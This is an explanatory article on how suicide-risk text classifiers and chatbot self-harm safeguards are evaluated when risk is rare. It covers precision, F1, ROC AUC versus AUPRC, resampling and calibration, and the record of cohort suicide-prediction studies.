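# Measuring suicide-risk text classifiers and chatbot self-harm safeguards when risk is rare

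## What the detectors and safeguards do, and how their errors are counted

A suicide-risk text classifier is a program that labels a post or message by whether it expresses suicidal thoughts, suicidal intent or self-harm. Researchers have built them since at least the mid-2010s, mostly using posts from Reddit, Twitter and the Chinese platform Weibo, hoping to reach people who never see a clinician. Companies that run chatbots now use them too, because some users of ChatGPT, Claude and emotional-support apps write that they want to die. A text is risk-bearing if it expresses suicidal thoughts, suicidal intent or self-harm under a stated labelling rule, and a detector is a program that identifies such texts.

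Only a small share of the texts people write indicate suicide risk. That share is the prevalence, or base rate, and it affects what a detector's scores mean. When prevalence is low, a detector can classify nearly every message correctly and still miss most of the people at risk. A detector that does find them can still raise far more false alarms than correct ones.

### Three targets

In this literature, "suicide risk" can mean at least three things: that a text expresses suicidal thoughts, that its author is in danger now, or that its author will later attempt suicide or die by it. A reader with a written rule can judge what a text expresses. Judging whether the author is in danger requires assessing the person, and learning whether the author later dies by suicide can take years of follow-up.

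*Detecting Suicidal Ideation on Forums* (Aladağ, Muderrisoglu and colleagues, 2018) lists five questions about a post, including whether its writer has suicidal ideation (thoughts of suicide), whether the writer might attempt suicide and whether the post is authentic. It treats these as separate problems and addresses only ideation. Two psychiatrists read 175 posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, and judged 25 of them not suicidal. Some of these asked how to help a friend, and others came from people who no longer wanted to die. But a severely depressed post on that forum counted as suicidal even without suicidal language, because the researchers took posting there as a sign in itself.

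Other papers conflate the targets. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) has "suicide risk" in its title, but its model predicts whether a text contains suicidal ideation. By contrast, *Suicide Risk and Protective Factors in Online Support Forum Posts* defines suicide risk estimation as assessing how likely someone is to attempt or die by suicide. In *Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?*, García-Martínez, López-del Hoyo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 18 studies and found the terms used inconsistently throughout. They warn that ideation, plans, attempts and deaths are "not interchangeable", and that a label on a post does not replace an independent assessment of the person who wrote it.

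One study in their review shows how poorly posts can match measured suicide risk. Of 976 Weibo users, 190 scored high on a questionnaire, the Suicide Probability Scale, and 117 had written about suicide on the platform, but only 51 were in both groups. A detector that found every suicidal post without error would therefore have missed 139 of the 190 high scorers, nearly three in four, and more than half of the users it would have flagged did not score high. The questionnaire is also imperfect, but reading posts more accurately would not close a gap this large, because most high scorers had written nothing about suicide on the platform.

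Death by suicide is even further removed from what these detectors measure. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) pooled 71 studies that recorded whether people had voiced suicidal ideation and whether they later died by suicide. About 41% of those who died by suicide had voiced it at the earlier assessment. Among people who had voiced it, 1.7% died by suicide over an average of about nine years. Outside psychiatric care, the two figures were 22% and 0.3%. The results varied greatly between studies, and they concern what people told clinicians and researchers, which may differ from what they post. Even so, they make it hard to treat a detector of suicidal language as a forecast of suicide. The language still warrants attention, and Aladağ and colleagues chose to detect ideation because everyone who expresses it should get support, whatever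 happens later.

### Four outcomes and the measures built on them

Once the target is defined, each text a detector reads falls into one of the four cells of the confusion matrix. Suppose a forum has 10,000 posts, 10 of them risk-bearing, and a detector flags 90% of the risk-bearing posts and correctly leaves 95% of the rest unflagged.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-bearing | 9 (true positives) | 1 (false negative, or miss) | 10 |
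| Not risk-bearing | about 500 (false positives, or false alarms) | about 9,490 (true negatives) | 9,990 |

The usual measures are ratios of these counts:

- Recall, which medical papers call sensitivity, is the share of risk-bearing posts that the detector flags: 9 / 10, or 90%.
- Specificity is the share of posts without risk that it leaves unflagged: 9,490 / 9,990, or 95%.
- Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged posts that really are risk-bearing: 9 / 509, or 1.8%.
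- Accuracy is the share of all posts that it labels correctly: (9 + 9,490) / 10,000, or about 95%.

A moderator who opened every flagged post would read about 57 of them for each one that showed risk. Recall, specificity and accuracy don't measure this ratio. It is high because there are 9,990 harmless posts, so wrongly flagging even a small fraction of them produces many false alarms.

A detector that flags nothing is right about all 9,990 harmless posts and wrong about the other 10. Its accuracy is 99.9%, nearly five percentage points higher than that of the detector that found nine people out of ten. Its recall is zero, and its precision is undefined because there are no flagged posts to divide by.

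Nobody would deploy such a program, but real detectors can behave somewhat like it. Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, ran several detectors on 900 simulated crisis messages and 900 ordinary ones. The filter made by Verily, the health company that employs eight of the paper's nine authors, missed 9 crisis messages and raised 7 false alarms. OpenAI's general moderation model missed 523 and raised 1 false alarm. With equal numbers of both kinds of message, accuracy ranks the two sensibly, at 99% and 71%. But if each detector kept its error rates on the forum of 10,000 posts, OpenAI's model would make about 17 mistakes and the Verily filter about 78. OpenAI's model would then have the higher accuracy, 99.8% against 99.2%, while missing about six of the ten posts it should flag.

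That comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI's moderation model, which was not made to detect everything the Verily set counts as a crisis. The set includes abuse, neglect, psychosis, violence and other emergencies, and only 200 of its 900 crisis messages were categorized as suicide (100) or self-harm (100). On a second set of 794 messages about suicide and self-harm, the model's recall was 88%, compared with 42% on the first. Its specificity fell from 99.9% to about 90%, probably in part because the ordinary messages in the first set were about things like appointments and insurance, which are easy to tell from a crisis.

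### Messages, conversations and users

Evaluations of forum detectors usually count errors by post. A chatbot company can count them by message, conversation, user, or user-week (one user active in one week), and the same system will have a different recall at each level.

If a detector catches half of all risk-bearing messages, and a conversation counts as found once any of its risk-bearing messages is flagged, a conversation with four such messages has about a 94% chance (1 − 0.5⁴) of being found, provided the errors are independent. They seldom are; for example, someone who writes in slang that the detector does not recognise will probably keep using it. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) found similar dependence in chatbot replies. Across 6,237 replies from 705 conversations, a risk factor detected in one reply tended to appear again in the next. If users' disclosures cluster in the same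 way, recall for these four-message conversations lies between 50% and 94%, and measuring it requires counting whole conversations. False alarms also accumulate. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and errors are again assumed to be independent, a harmless conversation of 50 messages has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

Judging a group of messages instead of a single message can also change the correct label. For *SuiChat-CN*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) grouped messages from Chinese Telegram chats into segments and had annotators label the risk in each. In one example, a user talks explicitly about death, but a friend's next message makes clear that the user has just lost a game, and experts judged the risk low. In another, the words were innocuous and only the surrounding messages revealed a high risk. Context had a smaller measured effect than such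 examples suggest. When the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5 only the suspicious message, its average recall over six categories fell from 71.2% to 68.6%, and the small model Qwen3-8B's recall did not fall. But they had used a list of warning words to pick out suspicious messages, so the remaining message was unusually informative.

When a classifier rates users rather than single posts, its results depend heavily on how researchers turn many posts into one label. The CLPsych 2019 shared task, a research competition, asked for one of four risk levels per Reddit user, based on all of that user's posts in r/SuicideWatch. *Weakly-Supervised Methods for Suicide Risk Assessment* (2021) describes a basic way to combine posts by averaging their numerical representations. Averaging can dilute a single alarming post among many calm ones, as Aladağ and colleagues had pointed out in earlier work on Weibo.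 *RSD-15K* (2025) labels each user with the risk level of their latest post, so someone who described an attempt last month and wrote something milder yesterday gets the milder label. Because the two data sets label users differently, a recall of 80% on one is not equivalent to 80% on the other.

Time matters in the same way for a chatbot's replies. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) reports that the model it tested acknowledged the risk in its first reply to 27% of prompts that mentioned past suicidal ideation. The odds of an acknowledgement rose by 62% with roughly every two further turns. The model would therefore score quite differently on a one-message test than on a ten-message test.

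OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives one prevalence per weekly user and another per message, and comparing them requires care. A person who explicitly states suicidal intent in ten messages in one week counts once in the first figure and ten times in the second. The user figure also covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure includes implicit signs of ideation.

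### The parts of a chatbot safeguard

A detector on a forum can only flag messages, but a chatbot also replies to them, and its reply may help or harm the user whether or not a detector flagged the message. The safeguard consists of the detector, the model's reply, and whatever follows a flag.

Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI, keeps these parts unusually separate. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversational model that was trained to recognise suicide risk and offer crisis resources itself, and a separate detector that monitors the user's text but has no access to the model's output. In the detector, a fast classifier tuned for high recall picks out candidates, and a slower language model tuned for precision then confirms or rejects them. A confirmed case triggers a banner with crisis resources and closer monitoring of the chatbot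 for up to five turns.

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has a similar division. It shapes Claude's replies through training and a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. A separate classifier triggers a banner with helplines. Anthropic intends this classifier to flag fiction about suicide too, so showing the banner for a short story is not an error, although the flag is often a false alarm if it is counted as a sign that the writer is in danger.

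A flag can trigger more than a banner. OpenAI has moved sensitive conversations to models it considers safer, and its post *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says that classifiers block replies that go against the models' safety training. The post also says that content sometimes gets through because a classifier underestimates its severity. In May 2026 OpenAI added an optional feature, described in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), that sends automatically flagged conversations to trained reviewers. They aim to look at each one within an hour and may then notify a friend or relative whom the user chose in advance. This review raises precision, because reviewers can dismiss false alarms before anyone is notified, but it cannot raise recall, because unflagged conversations never reach the reviewers, according to OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*.

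The safeguard can still work when the detector misses a risk, because the conversational model may respond to it separately. In an audit of 20,000 Ash conversations, Stamatis and colleagues confirmed 80 in which the detector had missed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The model's reply had given crisis resources in 77 of them. One user had set up a private code of shapes and colours for suicidal thoughts. When the user later wrote in this code, the detector did not flag it, but the conversational model, which had the user's explanation in its context, responded to it.

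Conversely, a detector can work but trigger little response. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide, have sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's systems had marked 377 of the messages as self-harm content. The parents allege, in a complaint quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, that the company could stop such conversations or flag them for human review, but never stopped these. OpenAI replied in court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and did not cause his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Whoever is right about the cause, a count of detected messages would record 377 successes in this case.

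A chatbot test can measure the detector, the reply or the whole system. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) measured the first two separately, checking whether language models could sort messages into the right crisis category and then grading replies on a five-point scale from harmful to fully appropriate. Anthropic ran its published tests of Claude's replies without the system prompt, so they measure the model but omit some of the product's protections for users.

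The detector that flags nothing is 99.9% accurate because almost every post is harmless. A similar problem can arise when developers test how assistants answer people who disclose suicidal thoughts. A test made up entirely of risky prompts would expose a system that never reacts, but a system that refuses every request and answers every message with a hotline number would get a perfect score. A figure from live traffic, where nearly all conversations are harmless, could hide missed disclosures just as accuracy does on the forum.

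## How each score changes as risk becomes rarer

Accuracy is a weighted average of recall and specificity, in which each counts in proportion to the size of its class:

accuracy = recall × prevalence + specificity × (1 − prevalence)

When half the posts on a forum are risk-bearing, recall and specificity count equally toward accuracy. When only one post in 2,000 is risk-bearing (a prevalence of 0.05%), recall has a weight of 0.0005. If a detector went from finding none of the risk-bearing posts to finding all of them, with the same specificity, its accuracy would rise by 0.05 percentage points. As prevalence approaches zero, accuracy approaches specificity and recall stops affecting it.

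Even at moderate prevalence, accuracy does not reliably indicate recall. In *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls*, Ma, El Hachem and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on calls to a Lebanese helpline. Depending on the definition of risk, 30% to 52% of the calls were positive. Most models had an accuracy between 65% and 90%, but their recall on the Arabic transcripts ranged from 28% to 100%. The researchers reported accuracy for completeness and did not use it to choose models.

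A working detector has higher accuracy than one that flags nothing only if its correct flags outnumber its false alarms, which means a precision above 50%. This follows from the formula because, compared with flagging nothing, each correct flag adds one correct label and each false alarm removes one. Few detectors exceed 50% precision when risk is rare.

### Precision

Precision depends on prevalence through Bayes' rule, which is easiest to follow in odds. The odds of something are its probability divided by the probability of the opposite, so a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. Out of all posts, the detector correctly flags a share equal to recall × prevalence, and wrongly flags a share equal to (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence). Dividing the first share by the second gives the odds that a flagged post is risk-bearing:

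odds after a flag = [prevalence / (1 − prevalence)] × [recall / (1 − specificity)]

The first bracket is the prior odds, the odds that a post is risk-bearing before the detector classifies it. The second is the positive likelihood ratio, the factor by which a flag multiplies those odds. Precision is the resulting odds divided by one plus the resulting odds.

The detector described earlier, with a recall of 90% and a specificity of 95%, has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. The table shows the same detector at different prevalences.

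| Prevalence | Prior odds | Precision | False alarms per correct flag | Accuracy | Accuracy of flagging nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 94.7% | 0.06 | 92.5% | 50% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 66.7% | 0.5 | 94.5% | 90% |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 15.4% | 5.5 | 94.95% | 99% |
| 0.05% | 1 to 1,999 | 0.9% | 111 | 95.0% | 99.95% |

As prevalence falls down the table, accuracy rises slightly and precision drops sharply. Once prevalence is well under 1%, precision is nearly proportional to it, so halving the prevalence roughly halves the precision.

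When risk is rare, raising recall improves precision only slightly. At a prevalence of 0.05%, a classifier with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate has a precision of 0.9%. Raising recall to 100% increases precision to 1.0%, whereas cutting the false-positive rate to 0.5% increases it to 8.3%. For half the flags to be right, the likelihood ratio (recall divided by the false-positive rate) would have to be 1,999. At 90% recall, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than about 1 harmless post in 2,200.

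### F1, its averages and balanced accuracy

Researchers who want a single score without accuracy's problem usually choose F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. The formula leaves out true negatives, so a detector gets no credit for the harmless posts it doesn't flag, and one that flags nothing scores zero.

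F1 falls as risk becomes rarer, even if the detector stays the same, because it is calculated partly from precision. An F1 of 0.77 on one data set and 0.26 on another may come from the same detector. F1 also doesn't show which errors a detector makes. Suppose a forum has 100 risk-bearing posts. One detector finds 90 of them and raises 210 false alarms, and another finds 30 and raises about 3. Both have an F1 of 0.45, but the first misses 10 risk-bearing posts and the second misses 70.

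In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) judged 32 measures on whether a model with correct probabilities gets the best expected score, and whether the measure either leaves out the consequences of errors or weighs them properly. Only F1 failed both tests. Its denominator gives misses and false alarms equal weight, regardless of how much harm each does in practice.

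Papers frequently report an average of two F1 scores, one for the risk-bearing class and one for the harmless class. Macro F1 counts the two classes equally, and weighted F1 counts them by size. Balanced accuracy, which is also called macro recall, is the plain average of recall and specificity. For the same detector as before, the scores are:

| Score | At 50% | At 10% | At 1% | At 0.05% | Flagging nothing, at 0.05% |
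|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, risk-bearing class | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Macro F1 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.496 | 0.500 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.999 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.925 | 0.925 | 0.925 | 0.925 | 0.500 |

Weighted F1 can be high even when a detector performs poorly on the rare class, which is the problem F1 was meant to solve. At a prevalence of 0.05%, it is 0.97 for a detector whose F1 on the risk-bearing class is 0.02, and even higher for one that flags nothing. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, therefore groups it with accuracy and finds no clear reason to prefer it. An additional error can also sometimes raise weighted F1.

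Macro F1 is better, but at very low prevalence it also ranks the detector that flags nothing slightly above the one that finds nine in ten risk-bearing posts. The harmless class contributes almost half a point to each detector's macro F1, and the working detector's false alarms lower its F1 on that class by more than its correct flags raise its F1 on the risk-bearing class.

The name "macro F1" is also ambiguous. Some papers average the F1 scores of the classes, as in the table, and others average precision and recall over the classes first, then take the harmonic mean of the two averages. Opitz cites a proof that the two formulas can differ by as much as 0.5. For the detector here, at a prevalence of 0.05%, the second formula gives 0.65 instead of 0.496. Readers often can't tell which formula a paper used. Of 42 overview papers from recent shared tasks in language processing, only 23.8%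 gave a formula for their metric.

Balanced accuracy doesn't change with prevalence, and a detector that flags nothing scores only 0.5, the same as guessing. Its weakness is that it gives a percentage point of recall the same weight as a percentage point of specificity. In a million posts with a prevalence of 0.05%, a point of recall is 5 risk-bearing posts and a point of specificity is 9,995 harmless ones. A detector can therefore have a balanced accuracy of 0.925 while 99% of its flags are wrong.

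### ROC AUC and the area under the precision-recall curve

All of these scores assume a fixed threshold. Most detectors give each text a number, and somebody decides how high that number must be for the text to be flagged. Lowering the threshold raises recall but also produces more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area under it, ROC AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen risk-bearing text gets a higher number than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 if the numbers are random and 1 if every risk-bearing text ranks above every harmless one.

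Each axis of the ROC curve is calculated from one class only, so prevalence doesn't affect the curve. In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) simulated three classifiers on data sets of 10,000 items, with one, nine or 99 negatives per positive. Each classifier's median ROC AUC stayed the same at all three ratios. But at a fixed point on the ROC curve of another simulated classifier, precision fell from 0.87 with nine negatives per positive to 0.39 with 99.

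The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, and the area under it is the AUPRC. Random scores give an AUPRC equal to the prevalence. An AUPRC of 0.10 is therefore no better than chance if a tenth of the posts are risk-bearing, but far better than chance if one in 2,000 is. Richardson and colleagues found that neither subtracting the prevalence nor dividing by it makes AUPRCs comparable across studies, because the effect of prevalence depends on the shape of each classifier's curve.

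#### The case for precision-recall curves

Many researchers learn to use the precision-recall curve when classes are unequal. *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006) is an early and much-cited source for this advice. It compares two algorithms on a cancer-detection data set with few positives. Their ROC curves were similar and close to the ideal corner, but their precision-recall curves showed one well ahead of the other and both with much room to improve. The curves differ because, when negatives are plentiful, thousands of extra false alarms barely raise the false-positive rate but greatly lower precision.

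Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, made the same argument with simulations. They compared a sample of 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives with a sample of 1,000 positives and 10,000 negatives, and the ROC plots were identical. At one point on the ROC curve, the classifier found 500 of the positives in both samples. It also raised 160 false alarms in the first sample, for a precision of about 75%, and 1,600 in the second, for a precision of about 25%.

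They then re-examined software that searches genomes for microRNA genes. On a test set with 111 positives and 13,444 negatives, one program had a ROC AUC of 0.886, the highest of five, and an AUPRC of 0.054. That AUPRC is more than six times what random scores would give, so the ranking was useful. But far fewer than half of the program's candidates were genes, despite the high ROC AUC.

#### The reply

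McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, accept that precision falls as positives become rarer. They dispute the conclusion that AUPRC is therefore the better measure for choosing between models. Their argument starts by writing both areas in terms of false-positive rates:

ROC AUC = 1 − average of [false-positive rate]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × average of [false-positive rate / share of all items flagged]

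Both averages set the threshold at the score of each positive item in turn. The only difference that depends on the model is that one divides by the share of items flagged. That share is small at high thresholds, so dividing by it gives more weight to false alarms near the top of the ranking.

Suppose a ranking contains 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, and one mistake is corrected by swapping a positive with the negative just above it. The swap raises ROC AUC by 1/40,000 wherever it happens in the ranking. Average precision, a common way to calculate AUPRC, rises by 0.025 if the swap moves the first positive from second place to first. If the swap moves the last positive from place 1,001 to place 1,000, average precision rises by only about 0.000001, which is about 25,000 times less.

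AUPRC suits tasks where only the top of the list matters and false positives waste money, such as picking a few molecules for costly laboratory tests. McDermott and colleagues recommend ROC AUC where misses do serious harm, as in early screening for cancer, because the cases a screening program misses are those with low scores. They also warn that AUPRC favours groups with higher prevalence. In one simulation of two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%, repeatedly choosing the model with the best AUPRC made the ranking worse within the 1% group, whereas choosing by ROC AUC improved it in both. The effect was milder on four real data sets. This bias could matter for a suicide-risk detector that serves several age groups or languages, if people in some of them disclose suicidal thoughts less often.

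The researchers also searched more than 1.5 million papers for the claim that AUPRC is better under imbalance, and found 424 that made it. Of these, 167 cited nothing, and another 135 cited only works that don't make the claim. The papers most often cited Davis and Goadrich, who had called the precision-recall curve more informative but never said that the area under it should replace ROC AUC. Van Calster and colleagues likewise see no reason to call ROC AUC misleading, since it is meant to measure how well a model separates two classes. They also object that AUPRC leaves out true negatives, which usually matter in medicine.

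#### How much of the dispute matters for rare risk

The two sides agree on the mathematics. Davis and Goadrich proved that if one detector's ROC curve is above another's everywhere, its precision-recall curve is too, and vice versa. The area under the ROC curve (ROC AUC) and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) can therefore rank two detectors differently only when the detectors' curves cross. In an example with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, one ranking put more than half the positives near the top and had a ROC AUC of 0.813 and an AUPRC of 0.514. The other had a higher ROC AUC, 0.875, but a lower AUPRC, 0.038.

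Which of those rankings is better for finding people at risk depends on how many flags someone can act on. The recommendation to use ROC AUC when missed cases do serious harm depends on being able to set a low threshold. That is reasonable if a flag only displays a helpline number. If a person has to read every flagged post, a low threshold is impractical at a prevalence of 0.05%, and only the top of the ranking is useful. Richardson and colleagues suggest measuring the ROC area only up to a false-positive rate of 10% when the top matters most. Even that range is much too wide for risk this rare, because a detector with perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 10% would have a precision of 0.5%.

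A forum or company can calculate how many false alarms to expect from the prevalence and the recall and specificity at the threshold it will use. It can't calculate this from ROC AUC or AUPRC. ROC AUC is still useful for comparing detectors across data sets with different prevalences, and AUPRC is useful for comparing them on the same data, provided the prevalence is reported next to it.

### What balancing the training data does

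Low prevalence is also a problem in training because a model can reduce its errors by rarely predicting risk. A common remedy is to balance the training data. Undersampling discards harmless examples, oversampling duplicates risk-bearing ones, and SMOTE (the synthetic minority oversampling technique) creates artificial examples by interpolating between real ones. Reweighting keeps the data unchanged but makes errors on the rare class count more, which has much the same effect as duplication.

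Changing the proportion of risk-bearing posts in the training data changes the prior odds that the model learns. With equal numbers of risk-bearing and harmless posts, it learns prior odds of 1 to 1. If the real prevalence is 1%, the prior odds should be 1 to 99, so the model's predicted odds are 99 times too high. A post with a 10% chance of being risk-bearing has odds of 1 to 9, but the model gives it odds of 11 to 1, or a 92% chance.

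The same arithmetic explains why balancing the training data seems to work. In the ideal case, flagging every text that the balanced model scores above 50% is equivalent to flagging every text that a model trained on the real proportions scores above 1%. Balancing raises recall because it effectively lowers the threshold, which can be done directly without changing the training data.

Tests on real data mostly support this. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained medical prediction models on ten data sets covering 605,842 patients, with prevalences from 1.9% to 34.9%. Balancing lowered the median ROC AUC by 0.002 to 0.01, so it did not improve ranking, and it made the predicted probabilities less accurate. For one model of undiagnosed diabetes, which 4% of participants had, undersampling left ROC AUC at 0.83 but raised the Brier score, the average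 squared error of the predicted probabilities, from 0.027 to 0.184. Giving every participant a 4% risk would have scored about 0.038. In the one case where undersampling clearly improved ROC AUC, from 0.88 to 0.91, AUPRC fell from 0.22 to 0.19.

ROC AUC and AUPRC cannot detect inflated probabilities, because both depend only on the order of the scores. Researchers need to check calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed risk, separately, but they often don't. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviewed 71 empirical studies and found none that reported a calibration measure.

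It is less clear whether the damage can be undone. In the ideal case, multiplying the predicted odds by the real prior odds and dividing by the prior odds in the resampled training data restores the correct odds. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found that this correction repaired the damage from undersampling but not from SMOTE, whose artificial examples distort more than the class proportions. Refitting the probabilities on separate data repaired the damage from both. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* describes simulations by other researchers in which such refitting did not always work. Liu also found that SMOTE usually improved the ranking enough to outweigh a small loss of calibration, but Andersen and colleagues did not find this in their larger collection of medical data.

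Undersampling has another drawback when risk is very rare, because it discards nearly all the harmless examples. In *Navigating extreme class imbalance in suicide risk prediction*, Kitchen, Belouali and colleagues (2026) used the health records of 1.65 million people in Maryland to predict death by suicide. They trained models at several ratios of deaths to controls and tested each at the ratio in the full data. In insurance claims, where 1 person in 437 had died by suicide, a model trained on equal numbers of deaths and controls had an AUPRC of 0.111, compared with 0.593 for one trained on the full data. Their ROC AUCs did not differ significantly.

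Since AUPRC covers every threshold, a shifted threshold can't explain that gap. The model must have ranked the highest-scoring people less accurately, probably because it had seen too few of the controls who resemble people at risk. This is a good reason to look at AUPRC alongside ROC AUC, whatever AUPRC's general merits. The loss was much larger than the slight falls in AUPRC that Andersen and colleagues mostly saw, perhaps because suicide deaths were rarer than any outcome in their data.

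### Why the test set needs the real prevalence

Balancing the training set can be defensible, but balancing the test set gives the wrong precision. On a balanced test set, the detector in the tables would have a precision of 94.7%, or one false alarm for every 18 correct flags. On a forum with a prevalence of 0.05%, the same detector would raise 111 false alarms for every correct flag. Andersen and colleagues therefore resampled only their training data. Duplicating posts to balance the data before splitting it is even worse, because copies of the same post can end up in both the training and test sets.

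Keeping the real prevalence is expensive when risk is rare. To collect 100 risk-bearing posts at a prevalence of 0.05%, annotators would have to read about 200,000. The alternative is to measure recall and specificity on an enriched test set and then calculate precision for the real prevalence with Bayes' rule. Opitz gives a convenient version of the calculation:

precision = recall × prevalence / share of all items flagged

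One can measure the share of posts flagged without labels by running the detector on live traffic and counting the flagged posts. If the detector has a recall of 90%, the prevalence is 1% and it flags 5.85% of posts, precision is 15.4%. A precision measured at one prevalence isn't enough by itself to calculate the precision at another.

The correction magnifies small uncertainties about specificity. Suppose a detector finds 90% of the risk-bearing posts in a test and raises no false alarms on 1,000 harmless ones. Its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, the upper 95% confidence limit. At a prevalence of 0.05%, its precision could be anything from 13% to 100%. Testing it on tens of thousands of harmless posts would narrow that range, while adding more risk-bearing posts would help little.

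Correcting for prevalence also assumes that the posts within each class resemble those in real use. In the tests by Nelson and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation model had a much higher false-positive rate on the set about suicide and self-harm than on ordinary messages. At a recall of 88% and a prevalence of 0.05%, precision would be about 28% using the rate from the ordinary messages, but about 0.4% using the rate from the suicide and self-harm set. Measuring the false-positive rate on a random sample of harmless messages from the service where the model is used would show which estimate is closer.

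## Cohort studies: predicting who will attempt or die by suicide

Psychiatrists faced the problem of predicting rare outcomes decades before anyone built a detector for online posts. Rosen's *Detection of Suicidal Patients* (1954) used suicide to illustrate the limits on predicting any infrequent event. In *Prediction of suicide in psychiatric patients* (1983), Pokorny tested the idea on 4,800 men admitted to a Veterans Administration hospital in Houston, using most of the measures earlier researchers had reported as predictive. He concluded that every method he tried produced "far too many false positive cases to be workable".

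Pokorny rated 803 of the men as high-risk, and 30 of them died by suicide in the next five years, as did 37 of the other 3,997 (Nielssen, Wallace and Large, 2017, *Pokorny's complaint*). His ratings therefore had a recall of 45%, a specificity of 84% and a precision of 3.7%. The odds of suicide were about four times as high in the high-risk group as in the rest.

Later models did little better. *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* (Corke, Mullin and colleagues, 2021) pooled 102 models from 86 papers, the oldest from 1966, covering 20 million people. Recall was 44% and specificity 84%, almost the same as Pokorny's. In the 36 cohort studies, precision was 2.8%, so about 34 of every 35 people flagged did not die by suicide. These figures are probably optimistic, because researchers tested each model on the same data they had fitted it to. Machine-learning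 models did better on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among the other models, those with two or three risk factors did as well as those with more.

### What machine learning changed

*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies, 44 of them from 2020 or later. Together, the studies covered 35 million records and 249,000 suicides or episodes of self-harm. The review included only deaths by suicide and self-harm treated in hospital as outcomes, and excluded studies that relied on self-reports.

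Most of the studies were cohort studies, which follow everyone in a group and count who has the outcome. The rest were case-control studies, which start with people who had the outcome (cases) and compare them with a chosen number who did not (controls). The pooled results were:

| Outcome and design | ROC AUC | Recall | Specificity | Likelihood ratio | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, cohort | 0.69 | 45% | 95% | 9.9 | 6% |
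| Self-harm, cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 95% | 9.4 | 17% |
| Either, cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 93% | 6.5 | 9% |
| Self-harm, case-control | 0.93 | 82% | 91% | 9.2 | 16% |

The review's summary gives recall as 45% to 82%, but the 82% comes only from case-control studies. In cohort studies, the models missed more than half of the people who went on to harm themselves or die by suicide. Spittal and colleagues conclude that machine learning predicts no better than the older questionnaires and is not accurate enough for screening or for deciding who gets treatment.

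The specificity of about 95% largely reflects how the reviewers chose thresholds. Where a study reported several, they took the one that flags the 5% of people with the highest scores. If the outcome is rare, nearly all of that 5% will be false alarms, so specificity will be close to 95% however good the model is. This choice also limits precision. If 0.7% of a group will die by suicide, a model that flags 5% of the group has a precision of only 14%, even if it flags everyone who will die by suicide.

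*Improving risk prediction for target subpopulations* (Barak-Corren, Castro and colleagues, 2023) reports counts for one such model. Among 7,560 patients with multiple sclerosis, 52 later showed suicidal behaviour. At a specificity of 95%, the model identified 12 of them, missed 40 and wrongly flagged 375 others. To identify 47 of the 52, it had to flag 3,961 patients, more than half the group.

The pooled precision of 6% for suicide may overstate the precision in most settings. Spittal and colleagues calculated it by Bayes' rule from an average prevalence of 0.7%, but eight of the twelve cohorts that predicted suicide had a prevalence of 0.2% or less. Two of the other four were Danish samples with prevalences of about 5%, partly because of how the researchers chose the comparison group. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a likelihood ratio of 9.9 gives a precision of about 1%. Reported precision was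 below 2% in seven of the eight low-prevalence cohorts. In the eighth it was 13.9%, with a likelihood ratio above 850. No other study in the review had a likelihood ratio above 100.

Spittal and colleagues also calculated how a model with a likelihood ratio of 10, slightly better than their pooled results, would perform over one year in different populations:

- For suicide in the general population, with a prevalence of 0.01%, precision would be 0.1%.
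- For suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm, with a prevalence of 2%, it would be 17%.
- For repeated self-harm after such treatment, with a prevalence of 16%, it would be 66%.

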